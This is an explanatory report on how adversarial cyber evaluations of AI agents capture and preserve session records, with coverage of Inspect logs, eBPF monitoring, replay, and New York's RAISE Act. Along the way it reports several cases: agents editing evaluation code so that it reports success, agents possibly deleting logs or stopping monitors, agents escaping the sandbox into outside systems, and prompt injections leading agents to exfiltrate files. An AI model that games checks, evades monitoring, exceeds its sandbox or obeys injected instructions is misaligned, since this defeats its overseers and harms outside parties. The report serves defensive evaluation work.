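# Session Logging and Reproducible Records in Adversarial AI Evaluations

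## What a session record is and when it counts as evidence

An adversarial evaluation tests an AI system by having it attack something or by trying to make it fail. In cybersecurity, the system is usually an AI agent (a language model connected to programs it can run), and the target is a computer or network that the evaluators have built for the test. The session record is all the data they keep about an attempt: the instructions, the model's reasoning and commands, the machines' replies, the test configuration and the saved files. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment, although most agent benchmarks report only whether the agent succeeded.

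### One run, from prompt to score

Cyber evaluations range from small puzzles called capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) to simulated company networks. In a CTF, the attacker has to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof of success. The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, includes a short example. The prompt tells the model that it is a CTF player and should explore the system and find the flag. The model has two tools, a command shell and a to-do list. Its commands run in a Docker container, a sandbox that isolates them from the evaluator's own machine.

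A run is one attempt at such a task. The harness, the software between the model and its tools, sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. The harness executes the command in the sandbox, returns the output to the model, and adds the reply and the output to the transcript, the ordered text of the run. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer, and the example allows three attempts at the answer. A scorer then checks the answer for the flag, and the run passes if the flag is there.

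Kirgis and colleagues divide the material from a run into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (the loop of model replies, tool calls and results) and outputs (the submission and its grading). Even the inputs can be hard to recover, because the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider may each supply part of the instructions.

### What a pass or a fail leaves open

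The scorer in the example checks only the string in the answer, not how the agent got it. An agent passes whether it broke into the system or found the flag in a blog post about the same challenge, which is one of the shortcuts that Kirgis and colleagues list from published log analyses.

A failure is no easier to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or it may have refused the task, which scorers commonly count as a failure. The harness may lack a tool that the task needs; in the studies that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10%. The scorer may be wrong, as when a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of agent tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The environment may be broken. The UK AI Security Institute's *Configuration Validation* guide describes a change in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers,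 that made many evaluations impossible to solve. Finally, the evaluator may have caused the failure by setting a low limit on how much text the agent may process. Cyber agents improve roughly log-linearly with this limit, so each tenfold increase adds a similar gain in performance.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) writes in *NovaFabric* that "every layer is a suspect". The model, prompts, tools and environment each change on their own schedule, and no single layer's log is enough to rule out the others as the cause of a problem.

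Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not be enough, because designers cannot anticipate every exploit and some differences between agents do not affect the outcome. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly submits the same answer as one that never considered it. Several of the authors work for organisations that build log-analysis tools, so they have some interest in the conclusion. But the documented scoring errors do not depend on that interest, and the authors do not claim that logs are sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation.

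### Three uses of a record

Evaluators may want a record to check a score, find the cause of a failure, or prove to an outsider what happened. A record that serves one purpose may well be useless for another.

To check a score, an analyst needs to know the rules the agent was given as well as its actions. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a record of the execution loop alone may be enough to find capable actions, but judging whether the agent cheated requires the full set of instructions and constraints. They also want the log to include the scorer's input, rubric and decision, because grading can introduce errors.

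Finding a cause requires knowing the state of each layer at the time of the run, including software versions, error messages, limits, and network settings. This is ordinary engineering work. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists operational troubleshooting as a use of forensic methods, alongside criminal investigation.

A record must meet a higher standard to convince an outsider, who may doubt the person who kept it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) requires findings that can withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. Ordinary agent logs fall short because they usually sit in conventional databases, where an administrator can alter or delete an entry without detection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili, who points this out, is promoting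 his own experimental software as the remedy, but the weakness exists whether or not the software fixes it. Screenshots are worse still because they may omit the preceding turns, the model version, or the retries that changed the outcome, as the research centre tairc notes in its essay *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*.

### Forensic soundness

Computer crime investigators, who faced the problem of proof long before AI evaluators did, call evidence that others can rely on "forensically sound". In *When Is Digital Evidence Forensically Sound?*, McKemmish (2008) found that practitioners applied the term to everything from disk-copying software to whole methods of analysis, with no clear definition. He proposed defining it as a transparent forensic process that "preserves the original meaning of the data" for production in court. His test has four criteria: the process must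 leave the meaning of the evidence unaffected, the examiners must identify and explain all errors, an independent party must be able to verify the whole process, and the analyst must have relevant experience.

A session record need not be perfect to count as evidence. A tool that displays dates in a different format does no harm, and an error is tolerable once somebody has explained its effect. For the same reason, a transcript with a documented gap can be sound. If nobody has checked a transcript for gaps, it is doubtful even if it happens to be complete.

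McKemmish names reliability and completeness as the two most critical properties. On completeness, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an internet best-practice document also known as RFC 3227, requires evidence to tell "the whole story and not just a particular perspective". A transcript gives only one perspective because it holds just the commands that passed through the harness and the text that came back. If a command starts a background program that keeps scanning the network, the transcript may hold only the line that launched it, and the program's later activity is recorded in the sandbox's system logs or in a capture of the network traffic.

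Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since its capture. The usual check is a message digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice changes if anyone alters the file. NIST advises analysts to compute and compare the digests of the original and the copy. A match is evidence only about the period after the first digest was computed. Cryptographic signatures have a similar limit, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes this limit in his own system.

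A modest cyber run can involve the harness's machine, an attacking container, a victim container and the model provider's servers. An analyst who wants to show that a command caused a change on the victim has to line up the logs from these systems, which is hard if their clocks disagree. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to note the difference between each system clock and universal time (UTC), and to mark every timestamp as UTC or local.

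Attribution ties the material to the event and to whoever acted. An attack may appear in a victim's log only as a connection from an address. Someone has to link that address to a particular run, and the run to a particular model. The last link is weak because a provider may update or retire a model without notice, so the model being examined may not be the one that acted. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration and serving context that produced it. They say forensics still lacks this capability.

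Chain of custody is the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did to it. Brezinski and Killalea say it should record where, when and by whom the evidence was discovered, collected and examined; the periods of custody; how the evidence was stored; and when and how each transfer took place. NIST adds that analysts should work only on a copy. In an evaluation by an outside tester, the provider may hold the model's serving logs while the tester holds the transcript, in which case assembling the record involves a transfer.

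The order of collection matters too, since some evidence disappears sooner than the rest. Brezinski and Killalea start with processor registers and cache, then move to memory and the tables of running programs and network routes, then temporary files and disks, and end with archival media. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a corresponding order for AI systems. It starts with memory on the model's processors, followed by the assembled context window (the full text presented to the model), network and tool traffic in transit, the host's memory, serving logs, document stores, and the agent's saved traces. Model weights and training data last longest. Evidence at the top of the list mostly can't be recovered afterward. If nobody logged the context window, it is usually lost when the request ends. Unlike a burglary investigator, an evaluator knows when the run will begin and can start recording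 beforehand.

All this takes effort, as Brezinski and Killalea admit, and a routine benchmark hardly needs a custody form for every run. NIST advises organisations to decide before collection whether the data may be needed for legal or disciplinary proceedings, and to preserve it by default when the need is unclear. The need is often unclear with an agent that attacks computers, because a routine run can turn into an incident partway through.

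### Rescoring, replay and rerun

A reader of the record may also want to repeat something, and "reproducible" can mean at least three different things in this context.

| Kind | What evaluators repeat | What they must have saved | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | The scorer, on the stored record | Submission and transcript, correct flag, scorer code; for a model used as grader, its version and rubric | The score follows from the record |
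| Replay | The recorded commands, in a restored environment | Exact commands with order and timing, attacker and victim images, network layout, task files | The commands have the recorded effects |
| Rerun | The whole task, with a live model, many times | Model version and settings, prompts, harness, tools, limits, safeguards, the environment, and the results of all earlier runs | The behaviour recurs at a similar rate |

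Rescoring saves time and compute because the evaluated model does not have to run again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* guide describes a command that applies the original scorer, or a different one, to a stored log and either appends the new scores or overwrites the old ones. Appending is safer for anyone who may later have to explain a changed result, since overwriting removes the earlier score. Rescoring does not work if the record lacks what the scorer needs, for example when success depends on the state of a victim machine that no longer exists.

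Replaying a session requires the same machine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Project Structure* page shows roughly what has to be kept for one task: a task file, a sandbox configuration, a recipe for building the victim's container image, and a solution script. Saving the built image as well as the recipe is prudent, because a recipe that downloads current software can produce a different machine next year. The trouble with Kali Linux shows how much such a change can matter. The Institute's solvability check is close to a replay. It runs the stored solution script and scores the result without calling a model, and any score below perfect points to a fault in the setup.

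An agent's own commands are harder to replay than a prepared solution because they may contain a password or session token that was valid only in the original run. The term "replay" is also ambiguous. Seyedkazemi Ardebili uses it for several procedures, including one that feeds the model's stored replies back to the agent software. In his tests, this procedure avoided live model calls in all ten scenarios, but only two of ten tool-using workloads ran to completion, because the system did not also substitute the stored tool responses.

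A rerun puts the live model back in, and with it the element of chance. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list model version, inference settings, random seed, tool state and provider updates among the things on which the result may depend. A single rerun that ends differently therefore does not refute the record, and evaluators have to compare rates. How they count matters a good deal. In Google DeepMind's CTF evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* page, the researchers ran each challenge ten times and reported success if at least one run succeeded. If the chance of success in one run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 this gives about 65% with ten runs and 41% with five. Two laboratories could thus test the same agent, differ only in the number of runs, and disagree about whether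 it can solve the challenge. The count of successes and attempts settles the matter, provided that somebody has kept the failed runs. (Resampling, in which researchers restart the model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, combines a fixed past with a live model.)

### Why cyber runs are hard to record

Unlike most software under test, a cyber agent could interfere with the record of its own test, since it has a command shell and its task is to get past controls. It could use the same commands it runs against the target to delete a log, stop a monitoring program or alter a system clock, whether or not its reasoning suggests that purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents modified evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of performance.

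Old advice about compromised computers fits this situation fairly well. Brezinski and Killalea warn investigators not to trust the programs on the system they are examining and to bring their own on read-only media. NIST recommends forwarding copies of logs to secure central servers, out of reach of an intruder who wants to tamper with them. For an evaluation, this means recording from outside the sandbox wherever possible. Even the harness is not entirely safe. The UK AI Security Institute's changelog for Inspect lists a fix to prevent agent commands from bypassing transcript recording. The entry is for a software fault and gives no report of an agent exploiting it, but transcripts from before such a fix are worth rechecking.

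Recording can also disturb the run. NIST cautions that turning on auditing during an incident may alter the evidence and alert the attacker. Similarly, an agent that lists the running programs in its container may find the monitor, and may then behave differently.

A refusal looks like a lack of skill in the score, so an evaluator who wants to measure skill has a reason to test a model with its refusals or filters reduced. The record must then state which safeguards were active, or a reader will assume the result shows how the public product behaves. The record may also contain working attack code, which limits who can safely read it. The tairc essay suggests restricted annexes and digests for such material, so that a public summary can refer to evidence that only some people may open.

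It is also unclear which logs belong in the record. Evaluators plan their logging around the sandbox, but an agent may reach machines outside it, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Part of the evidence is then in the logs of an organisation that never agreed to take part in the test.

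## How an agent's session is captured, and where data is lost

Evaluators can record a session at six layers of the test environment: the interface to the model, the harness, the sandbox, the network, the scorer and the configuration. A transcript covers only the first two.

### What only one layer can show

The model interface is the connection over which the harness sends requests to the model's provider and receives replies. Only this layer has the exact text that the model received, with the tool descriptions, message history and settings. The evaluator's settings file is a poor substitute because software along the way may change the values. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning* page lists many such changes in Inspect. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is, so Inspect drops the value with a warning. If the evaluator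 sets no reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers), the provider's default applies, which is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. Two runs with the same settings file can therefore differ in effort. The provider may also make changes that the evaluator cannot observe. For example, DeepSeek currently runs low-effort requests to its deepseek-v4-pro model at high effort.

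The harness controls what happens after the model replies. Only the harness can record which tool calls it carried out, how often it retried a request, when it shortened the message history, and which sub-agent (another agent that handles part of the task) made each call. The command in the reply may differ from the one that ran. In Inspect, a person or program that reviews tool calls can approve, modify, reject or escalate a call, or end the run, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* reference. A command may also run more than once, because the sandbox software can retry it up to twice after a timeout unless the evaluator turns this off, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing* guide. Repetition matters if the command changes the system, for example by adding a user account, but not if it only lists a directory.

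The commands take effect in the sandbox, where the operating system can record which processes a command started, which further processes those started, and which files they read or changed. For interactive programs such as text editors, a terminal recording also keeps timing and the screen contents, which plain output tends to garble.

Network activity can be recorded in DNS logs, proxy logs and packet captures. DNS translates names into numeric addresses, and a DNS log lists the names a machine looked up, even if it never connected to them. If an agent uses a numeric address directly, the DNS log has no entry for it. A proxy, a server that relays traffic, can log each web request and response. A packet capture copies everything that crosses a network link, including port scans and other traffic that bypasses the proxy, but encrypted contents remain unreadable.

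An accurate log of request destinations can still miss an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case from Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files, and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's API was permitted. To tell this upload from a legitimate one, an investigator would need to know which key the request carried. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token.

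The scorer's record shows why a run passed or failed. A scorer may inspect files or services on the victim machine as well as the submission, and the scorer's record may be the only record of the machine's state at that moment.

An analyst can use the configuration to work out what the other layers should have contained. If a network log is empty, the agent may not have tried to connect, or it may have had no network. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, an extension of Inspect for cyber evaluations, uses one configuration file for the evaluation and another for its infrastructure, and an evaluator needs to keep both. Small omissions in such files can have large effects. If the evaluator supplies no container configuration, Inspect generates one that blocks network access. A custom file replaces the generated one completely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so a custom file with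 no network settings leaves that access on.

### The Inspect log

Inspect writes one log file for each task in an evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Log Files* page, the file starts with whether the evaluation finished, the task and model, the sequence of steps, the aggregate results, token use, and any error that stopped the evaluation. The individual samples follow. A sample is one item of the task, such as a CTF challenge, and an epoch is one repetition, so each sample in each epoch is a run.

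Each run contains the input, the target answer, the messages, the final output, the scores and a list of events. The messages are the conversation, and the events list everything the harness did, in order. A model event records the input, the available tools, the settings, the output, the number of retries, the completion time and whether the reply came from a cache or a fresh call. A tool event records the function, its arguments, its result and any error. Other events record approvals, sandbox operations, changes to stored state, limits that ended the run, and scores, including intermediate ones. Markers show where each span of work begins and ends, so an analyst can arrange the events in a tree, which helps separate the work of sub-agents.

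The log records a run's settings fairly thoroughly. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* reference lists the model and its generation settings, software package versions, the sandbox type and configuration file, and the limits on tokens, time and cost. The log also records changes an operator made during the run and any fallback from one model to another. For the evaluation's source code, it stores the commit (the identifier of a saved version) and a flag for uncommitted changes. The flag shows that the commit is not exactly the code that ran, but the listed fields don't include the changes themselves. Container image tags are similarly imprecise. A tag such as "python:3.12-bookworm" can refer to a different image after the publisher updates it, so the evaluator should specify the image by its digest.

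Evaluators can export the configuration from a log and start a new run with it. They can also retry an interrupted evaluation from its log, but UK AISI warns that this runs code named in the log, so it is unsafe to retry logs from untrusted sources.

Inspect logs the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for failed calls, unless the evaluator asks for all of them. It always logs the provider's identifier for the response. It also logs request identifiers for most major providers, except in batch mode. An outside tester can use these identifiers to ask the provider about a specific call, which helps if the provider has kept its own logs.

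The log mostly ends at the interface between the harness and the sandbox. Sandbox events record only command executions, file reads and file writes. They do not record what a command does afterwards, so process monitoring, packet captures and the victim's system logs have to come from other tools. A custom tool's code runs on the evaluator's machine, and only the work it passes to the sandbox runs inside the container. If such a tool fetches a web page directly, the container's network rules do not apply, and a capture of the container's traffic misses the request. Inspect's web search also bypasses the sandbox.

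A log may be missing events that belong in it. The UK AI Security Institute's changelog lists a fix for a bug in which Inspect dropped sandbox events from some tasks while another task was suppressing its own. Logs can also be edited. Inspect's function for changing a score keeps the original value and records the editor's name and reason, but the name is whatever the editor typed. A user can also change other fields and save the file, and only a tamper-evident log would reveal that.

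### Recording from outside the agent

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both the conversation and its effects without changing the agent's software. It uses eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that runs small, checked programs when selected events occur. One program attaches to the read and write functions of encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, where it can copy the model's prompts and replies in plain text. Another detects new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel tracks the parent-child links among the agent's processes and discards events from unrelated programs.

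AgentSight uses three clues to connect a reply with its effects: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a filename, address or command from the reply appears in the action. A second language model then checks the combined trace for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, the researchers told a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, disguised as a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the first web request to the transfer, and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the sequence as an attack. The researchers built this one attack themselves, and they report no rate of missed events or false alarms.

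AgentSight seems to slow an agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed the coding agent Claude Code on three jobs, running each job three times with monitoring and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for reading a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, or 2.9% on average. These figures are rough estimates because a hosted model's response time varies from call to call. The figure for writing code is especially uncertain because the difference was only about one second.

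Zheng and colleagues criticise the recording functions of agent frameworks because a single shell command can move the agent's activity outside what the framework records. They say ordinary system monitors have the opposite fault, recording that a program wrote a file but not the instruction that led to it. The second criticism matters less in an evaluation, where the harness already records the instructions. A system monitor and a good transcript may together show both the activity and the instructions behind it, if somebody aligns them.

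AgentSight would also need some adaptation. Claude Code sends its requests and starts its commands from one machine, whereas an Inspect harness calls the model from outside the container. Docker starts the container's processes through its own service, so they do not descend from the harness, and AgentSight would have to trace the process tree from the container instead. The researchers call their observation points "tamper-proof", which is too strong for a cyber evaluation because a container shares the host's kernel, and an agent that took control of the kernel could switch off the monitor. UK AISI warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights within its container, which would bring it closer to controlling the kernel.

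### One download command in every layer

Suppose that an agent in a cyber exercise wants a scanning script from a server in the test network. It asks its shell tool to run this command:

`curl -s -o /tmp/scan.py https://files.range.example/scan.py`

Curl is a common download program. The option `-s` suppresses progress and error messages, and `-o` names the file where the result is saved. Suppose the evaluators have installed a proxy that intercepts and decrypts web traffic, and the requested file is missing from the server. The server returns an error page, which curl saves under the requested name. Curl then reports success, since by default it does not treat an error page as a failure.

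| Layer | Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | The full request, the reply containing the command, and the provider's identifiers | Did the model ask for the download, and what had it read beforehand? |
| Harness | The tool call, start and end times, an empty result and no error | Did the command run, and what did the model learn from it? |
| Sandbox | A shell starts curl; curl opens a connection and creates `/tmp/scan.py`; the file's size and digest | Which program acted, and what did it leave on the disk? |
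| DNS log | A lookup of files.range.example and the address returned | Where did the name lead at that moment? |
| Proxy | A request for `/scan.py`, status 404 (not found), and the error page | What did the server send? |
| Packet capture | An encrypted exchange, with times, addresses and sizes | Was there other traffic at the same time? |
| Scorer | The final answer and the grade, with no mention of the download | Did the run count as a success? |
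| Configuration | Image digest, network rules, proxy certificate and server files | Was the download permitted, and should the file have been there? |

The transcript makes the download look successful. If the agent then runs the file as a Python script, Python reports a syntax error because the file contains a web page. An analyst with only the transcript might blame the model for choosing a broken script, but the proxy log and the configuration show that the evaluators forgot to put the file on the server.

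If the agent had piped the download straight into the Python interpreter, there would be no saved file to examine, and only the proxy would have a readable copy of what the server sent.

### How ordinary runs lose data

Long command output is often cut. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep the last 10 MB of each output stream and discard anything earlier. If a network scan prints 12 MB to one stream, the first 2 MB are missing from every part of the log. The command still counts as successful, and UK AISI warns that its output "may be silently incomplete". The harness may shorten the result again before passing it to the model, and the tool event then records how many bytes the harness cut. The sandbox event keeps only 100 lines of output. UK AISI suggests writing large outputs to a file.

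The shortened text is still the right evidence for what the model knew, because the model read no more than that, but it is poor evidence for what the command found. An evaluator who wants evidence of both has to store the full output separately. Pydantic's *Tool output limits*, the documentation of another agent framework, describes an option that saves the full output and gives the model a tool to read parts of it. The framework's options for truncating or summarising the output keep no copy.

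A background process may keep running after the harness cancels the tool call that started it. Pydantic documents an example with Modal, a cloud sandbox service. If the harness stops waiting for a command there, the command keeps running until its deadline or until someone shuts down the sandbox. The transcript might show a scan as cancelled while it continues, and the victim's log would then contain connections that match no current tool call. A process monitor can trace these connections to the original command, but it has to run for as long as the sandbox exists, even after the agent submits its answer.

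Encryption hides the contents of network traffic from a packet capture. Evaluators can decrypt the traffic at a proxy, as in the download example, or copy the unencrypted text at the encryption library, as AgentSight does. The proxy works only if programs in the sandbox accept its certificate. Some accept only a particular certificate and will fail, which alters the test. A library probe must match the encryption library a program uses, and an attacker's tool may well include its own. Evaluators should plan for some unreadable traffic and record at least its timing, size and destination.

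A small clock error can mislead an analyst who lines up the logs. AgentSight looks for actions within half a second of a reply. If the victim's clock is two seconds ahead of the harness's clock, an analyst who applies the same window will miss the true match and may pair the action with a later command. Containers on one host share its clock, but virtual machines and cloud services have their own. Evaluators can easily check for clock errors by sending a request with a unique string through every layer at the beginning and end of the run. The two sets of timestamps show how far apart the clocks were and whether they drifted.

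Long runs also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. The harness then compacts the context, meaning it shortens the history before sending it. UK AISI's *Compaction* guide sets the default threshold at 90% of the model's limit and describes several methods. A model may write a summary to replace the conversation, or the harness may delete old reasoning and tool results or drop the oldest messages. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their own compaction, which turns the conversation into a provider-specific form that an evaluator may be unable to read.

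Inspect's agents keep the full history as well as the shortened input, and an analyst needs both. Suppose an agent reads in a file at turn 20 that a certain machine is off limits, and a summary at turn 200 leaves this out. At turn 210 the agent attacks the machine. In the full history, this looks like deliberate disobedience, but the input at turn 210 shows that the model no longer had the warning. (Inspect's summary method preserves the original instructions, so a rule in the prompt would have survived.) Other software may not mark where compaction occurred. *Session compaction*, a proposal by benbrandt, explains that the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, had no way to report it, so agents had to omit the event, use a non-standard message, or describe it as ordinary text. The proposal adds a dedicated message.

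The provider may withhold the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* page states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Newer Claude models return an empty reasoning field by default, so an evaluator who does not change the setting records no readable reasoning. Each reasoning block also carries an encrypted copy of the full text, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt when the user sends it back to continue the conversation. An evaluator should save these copies, although Anthropic does not offer to decrypt them for an investigation. Anthropic bills for all the reasoning tokens, so the token count gives some idea of how much text is missing.

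OpenAI similarly shows users only a summary of the reasoning, according to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, its guide for o3 and o4-mini. With o3, even the summary was sometimes missing, particularly in requests that included tools, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. Evaluations of agents nearly always include tools. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the raw text is available from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can run on their own machines.

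Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer is a risky workaround. Anthropic says several Claude models may refuse such a request, and the response then gives the refusal category as "reasoning_extraction". If the log omits the category, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model refused to carry out the cyberattack.

Crashes can destroy whatever the harness has not yet written. Inspect buffers a number of finished runs before adding them to the log file, and UK AISI notes that it writes less often when many runs are simultaneous. A separate database on the evaluator's machine holds events from runs in progress, and a recovery command combines it with the log file. If that machine is lost, the events are lost too, unless the evaluator has set Inspect to copy them at regular intervals to a log directory on another machine.

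Recovery can also make a log look more complete than it is. By default, Inspect marks the interrupted runs as cancelled, so a later retry repeats them. If the operator chooses to treat them as terminated instead, the recovered log may have the status "success" even though some runs never finished. Analysts should check the log's status and also check each run for errors.

### Storage for a thousand long runs

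Evaluators often discard data to save space. To estimate how much space they would need to keep it, assume a thousand eight-hour runs of 500 turns each. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens of new text, or 8 kB at about four bytes per token. The model can read the whole history, so the harness never compacts it. Each turn also runs one command, which produces 1,000 process and file events of 300 bytes each. Each run changes 0.5 GB of files and averages one megabit per second of network traffic. Real runs will differ, especially in network traffic.

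If a run has 500 turns and each adds 8 kB of text, storing the text once takes 4 MB. But a model normally receives the entire history on every turn. If the log stores each input in full, turn 1 takes 8 kB, turn 2 takes 16 kB, and so on. For N turns that each add s bytes, the total is s × N(N + 1)/2. For this run, that is about 1 GB, or 250 times the size of the text.

| Data for 1,000 runs, uncompressed | Calculation per run | Total |
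|---|---|---|
| Text, stored once | 500 × 8 kB = 4 MB | 4 GB |
| Text, full input stored at every turn | 8 kB × 125,250 ≈ 1 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Process and file events | 500 × 1,000 × 300 bytes = 150 MB | 150 GB |
| Changed files | 0.5 GB | 500 GB |
| Packet capture | 28,800 seconds × 0.125 MB = 3.6 GB | 3,600 GB |

With the text stored only once, the data total about 4.3 TB, most of it packet captures. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, storage costs about $85 a month, which is probably small compared with the cost of running the models. An evaluator who needs to save money could keep full packets for a few weeks and then retain only the times, addresses and sizes, but would have little reason to delete the text.

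Recent versions of Inspect store repeated messages once and use better compression. UK AISI reports that logs from typical agent benchmarks take up about a tenth of the space they did before, with larger savings on longer tasks. To save storage, Inspect still leaves most raw API calls out of the log by default. That default made more sense when every logged call repeated the conversation history. The new format also stores content repeated across raw calls only once, so evaluators of long cyber runs can probably log every call without using too much storage.

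### When isolation keeps the monitor out

Stronger isolation can reduce what evaluators see. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork entirely inside a virtual machine with its own kernel, file system and process table. Prospective corporate customers asked why their endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs on a computer for signs of an attack, could not monitor what Claude was doing. Anthropic answered that the barrier that contained Claude also kept out the security software. From the host computer, the whole virtual machine looked like one opaque process. An eBPF monitor on the host would also miss activity inside the virtual machine, since the guest's processes run under a different kernel.

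Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators export event logs afterwards in OTLP, a standard format for monitoring data. The company concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring". The delay matters because, according to the same article, once a malicious tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised API call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them. The export is also less independent than the customer's own monitor, because its contents depend on what Anthropic's software logs.

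Evaluators who put a cyber agent in a virtual machine face the same trade-off, but they build the machine themselves, so they can install a process monitor in the guest and forward its events continuously to another computer, as NIST recommends for logs in general. They can also capture traffic at the virtual network connection and copy the virtual disk from the host, which the agent cannot access unless it escapes. The harness can also run outside the virtual machine, where it can keep writing the transcript if the machine crashes. Anthropic later moved the software that runs Claude's conversation out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside, because any failure during startup had made the product unusable.

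## What laws, standards and testing agreements require

In 2025, the New York legislature passed a bill that required large AI developers to keep safety test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. Legislators have since replaced the text, and the version that applies from January 1, 2027 omits the clause. Most other written rules on AI testing deal with what developers publish or how they contain a model, and largely leave the contents of the session record to whoever runs the test.

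### New York's replication clause

The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required certain developers to record, before deploying a model, the specific tests and results they had used to assess its risks. The record needed "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and the developer had to keep it for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. This version covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model (roughly, a very large and expensive one) and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models.

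Replicating the procedure of a cyber evaluation would require the same saved configuration as a rerun, but not the transcript of what the agent wrote and did. A developer that saved the configuration and scores but deleted the transcript would probably still have complied. An outsider could then have rerun the test, but could not have checked whether the original agent passed by cheating.

Developers had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible". The duty also depended on deployment, which under the act did not include evaluation. The research model behind most of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the duty might not have covered its tests. The act let the attorney general demand to see a developer's safety protocol but gave no such right for the test records.

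Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the entire earlier article with a new one. The new article's only retention rule is that a developer who redacts a document the act requires it to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years.

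A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates) must publish a framework describing its procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer can produce all these documents without keeping transcripts of its test sessions.

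Some provisions may still encourage developers to keep logs. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and a log would help a developer defend its account of a test. The act does not require a developer's framework to include a logging rule, but a large developer must comply with its own framework, so any logging rule it includes becomes enforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

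Under the act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. In the report, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a brief description, and states whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach or preserve any logs.

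Many incidents in cyber evaluations would fall below the reporting threshold. Most of the categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. An agent that leaves its sandbox and breaks into a company's server may not trigger a report if nobody is hurt. The state office that administers the act can add reporting and publication requirements, including for information after an incident.

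### Other American laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 adds little on test records. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. California also has the five-year rule for redacted information.

Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, and a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), takes a similar approach. Under its July 22 text, licensed organisations would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. Developers might keep better records if they expect an outsider to read them. But auditors may review a framework without reading any transcripts, and they cannot read transcripts that the developer has deleted.

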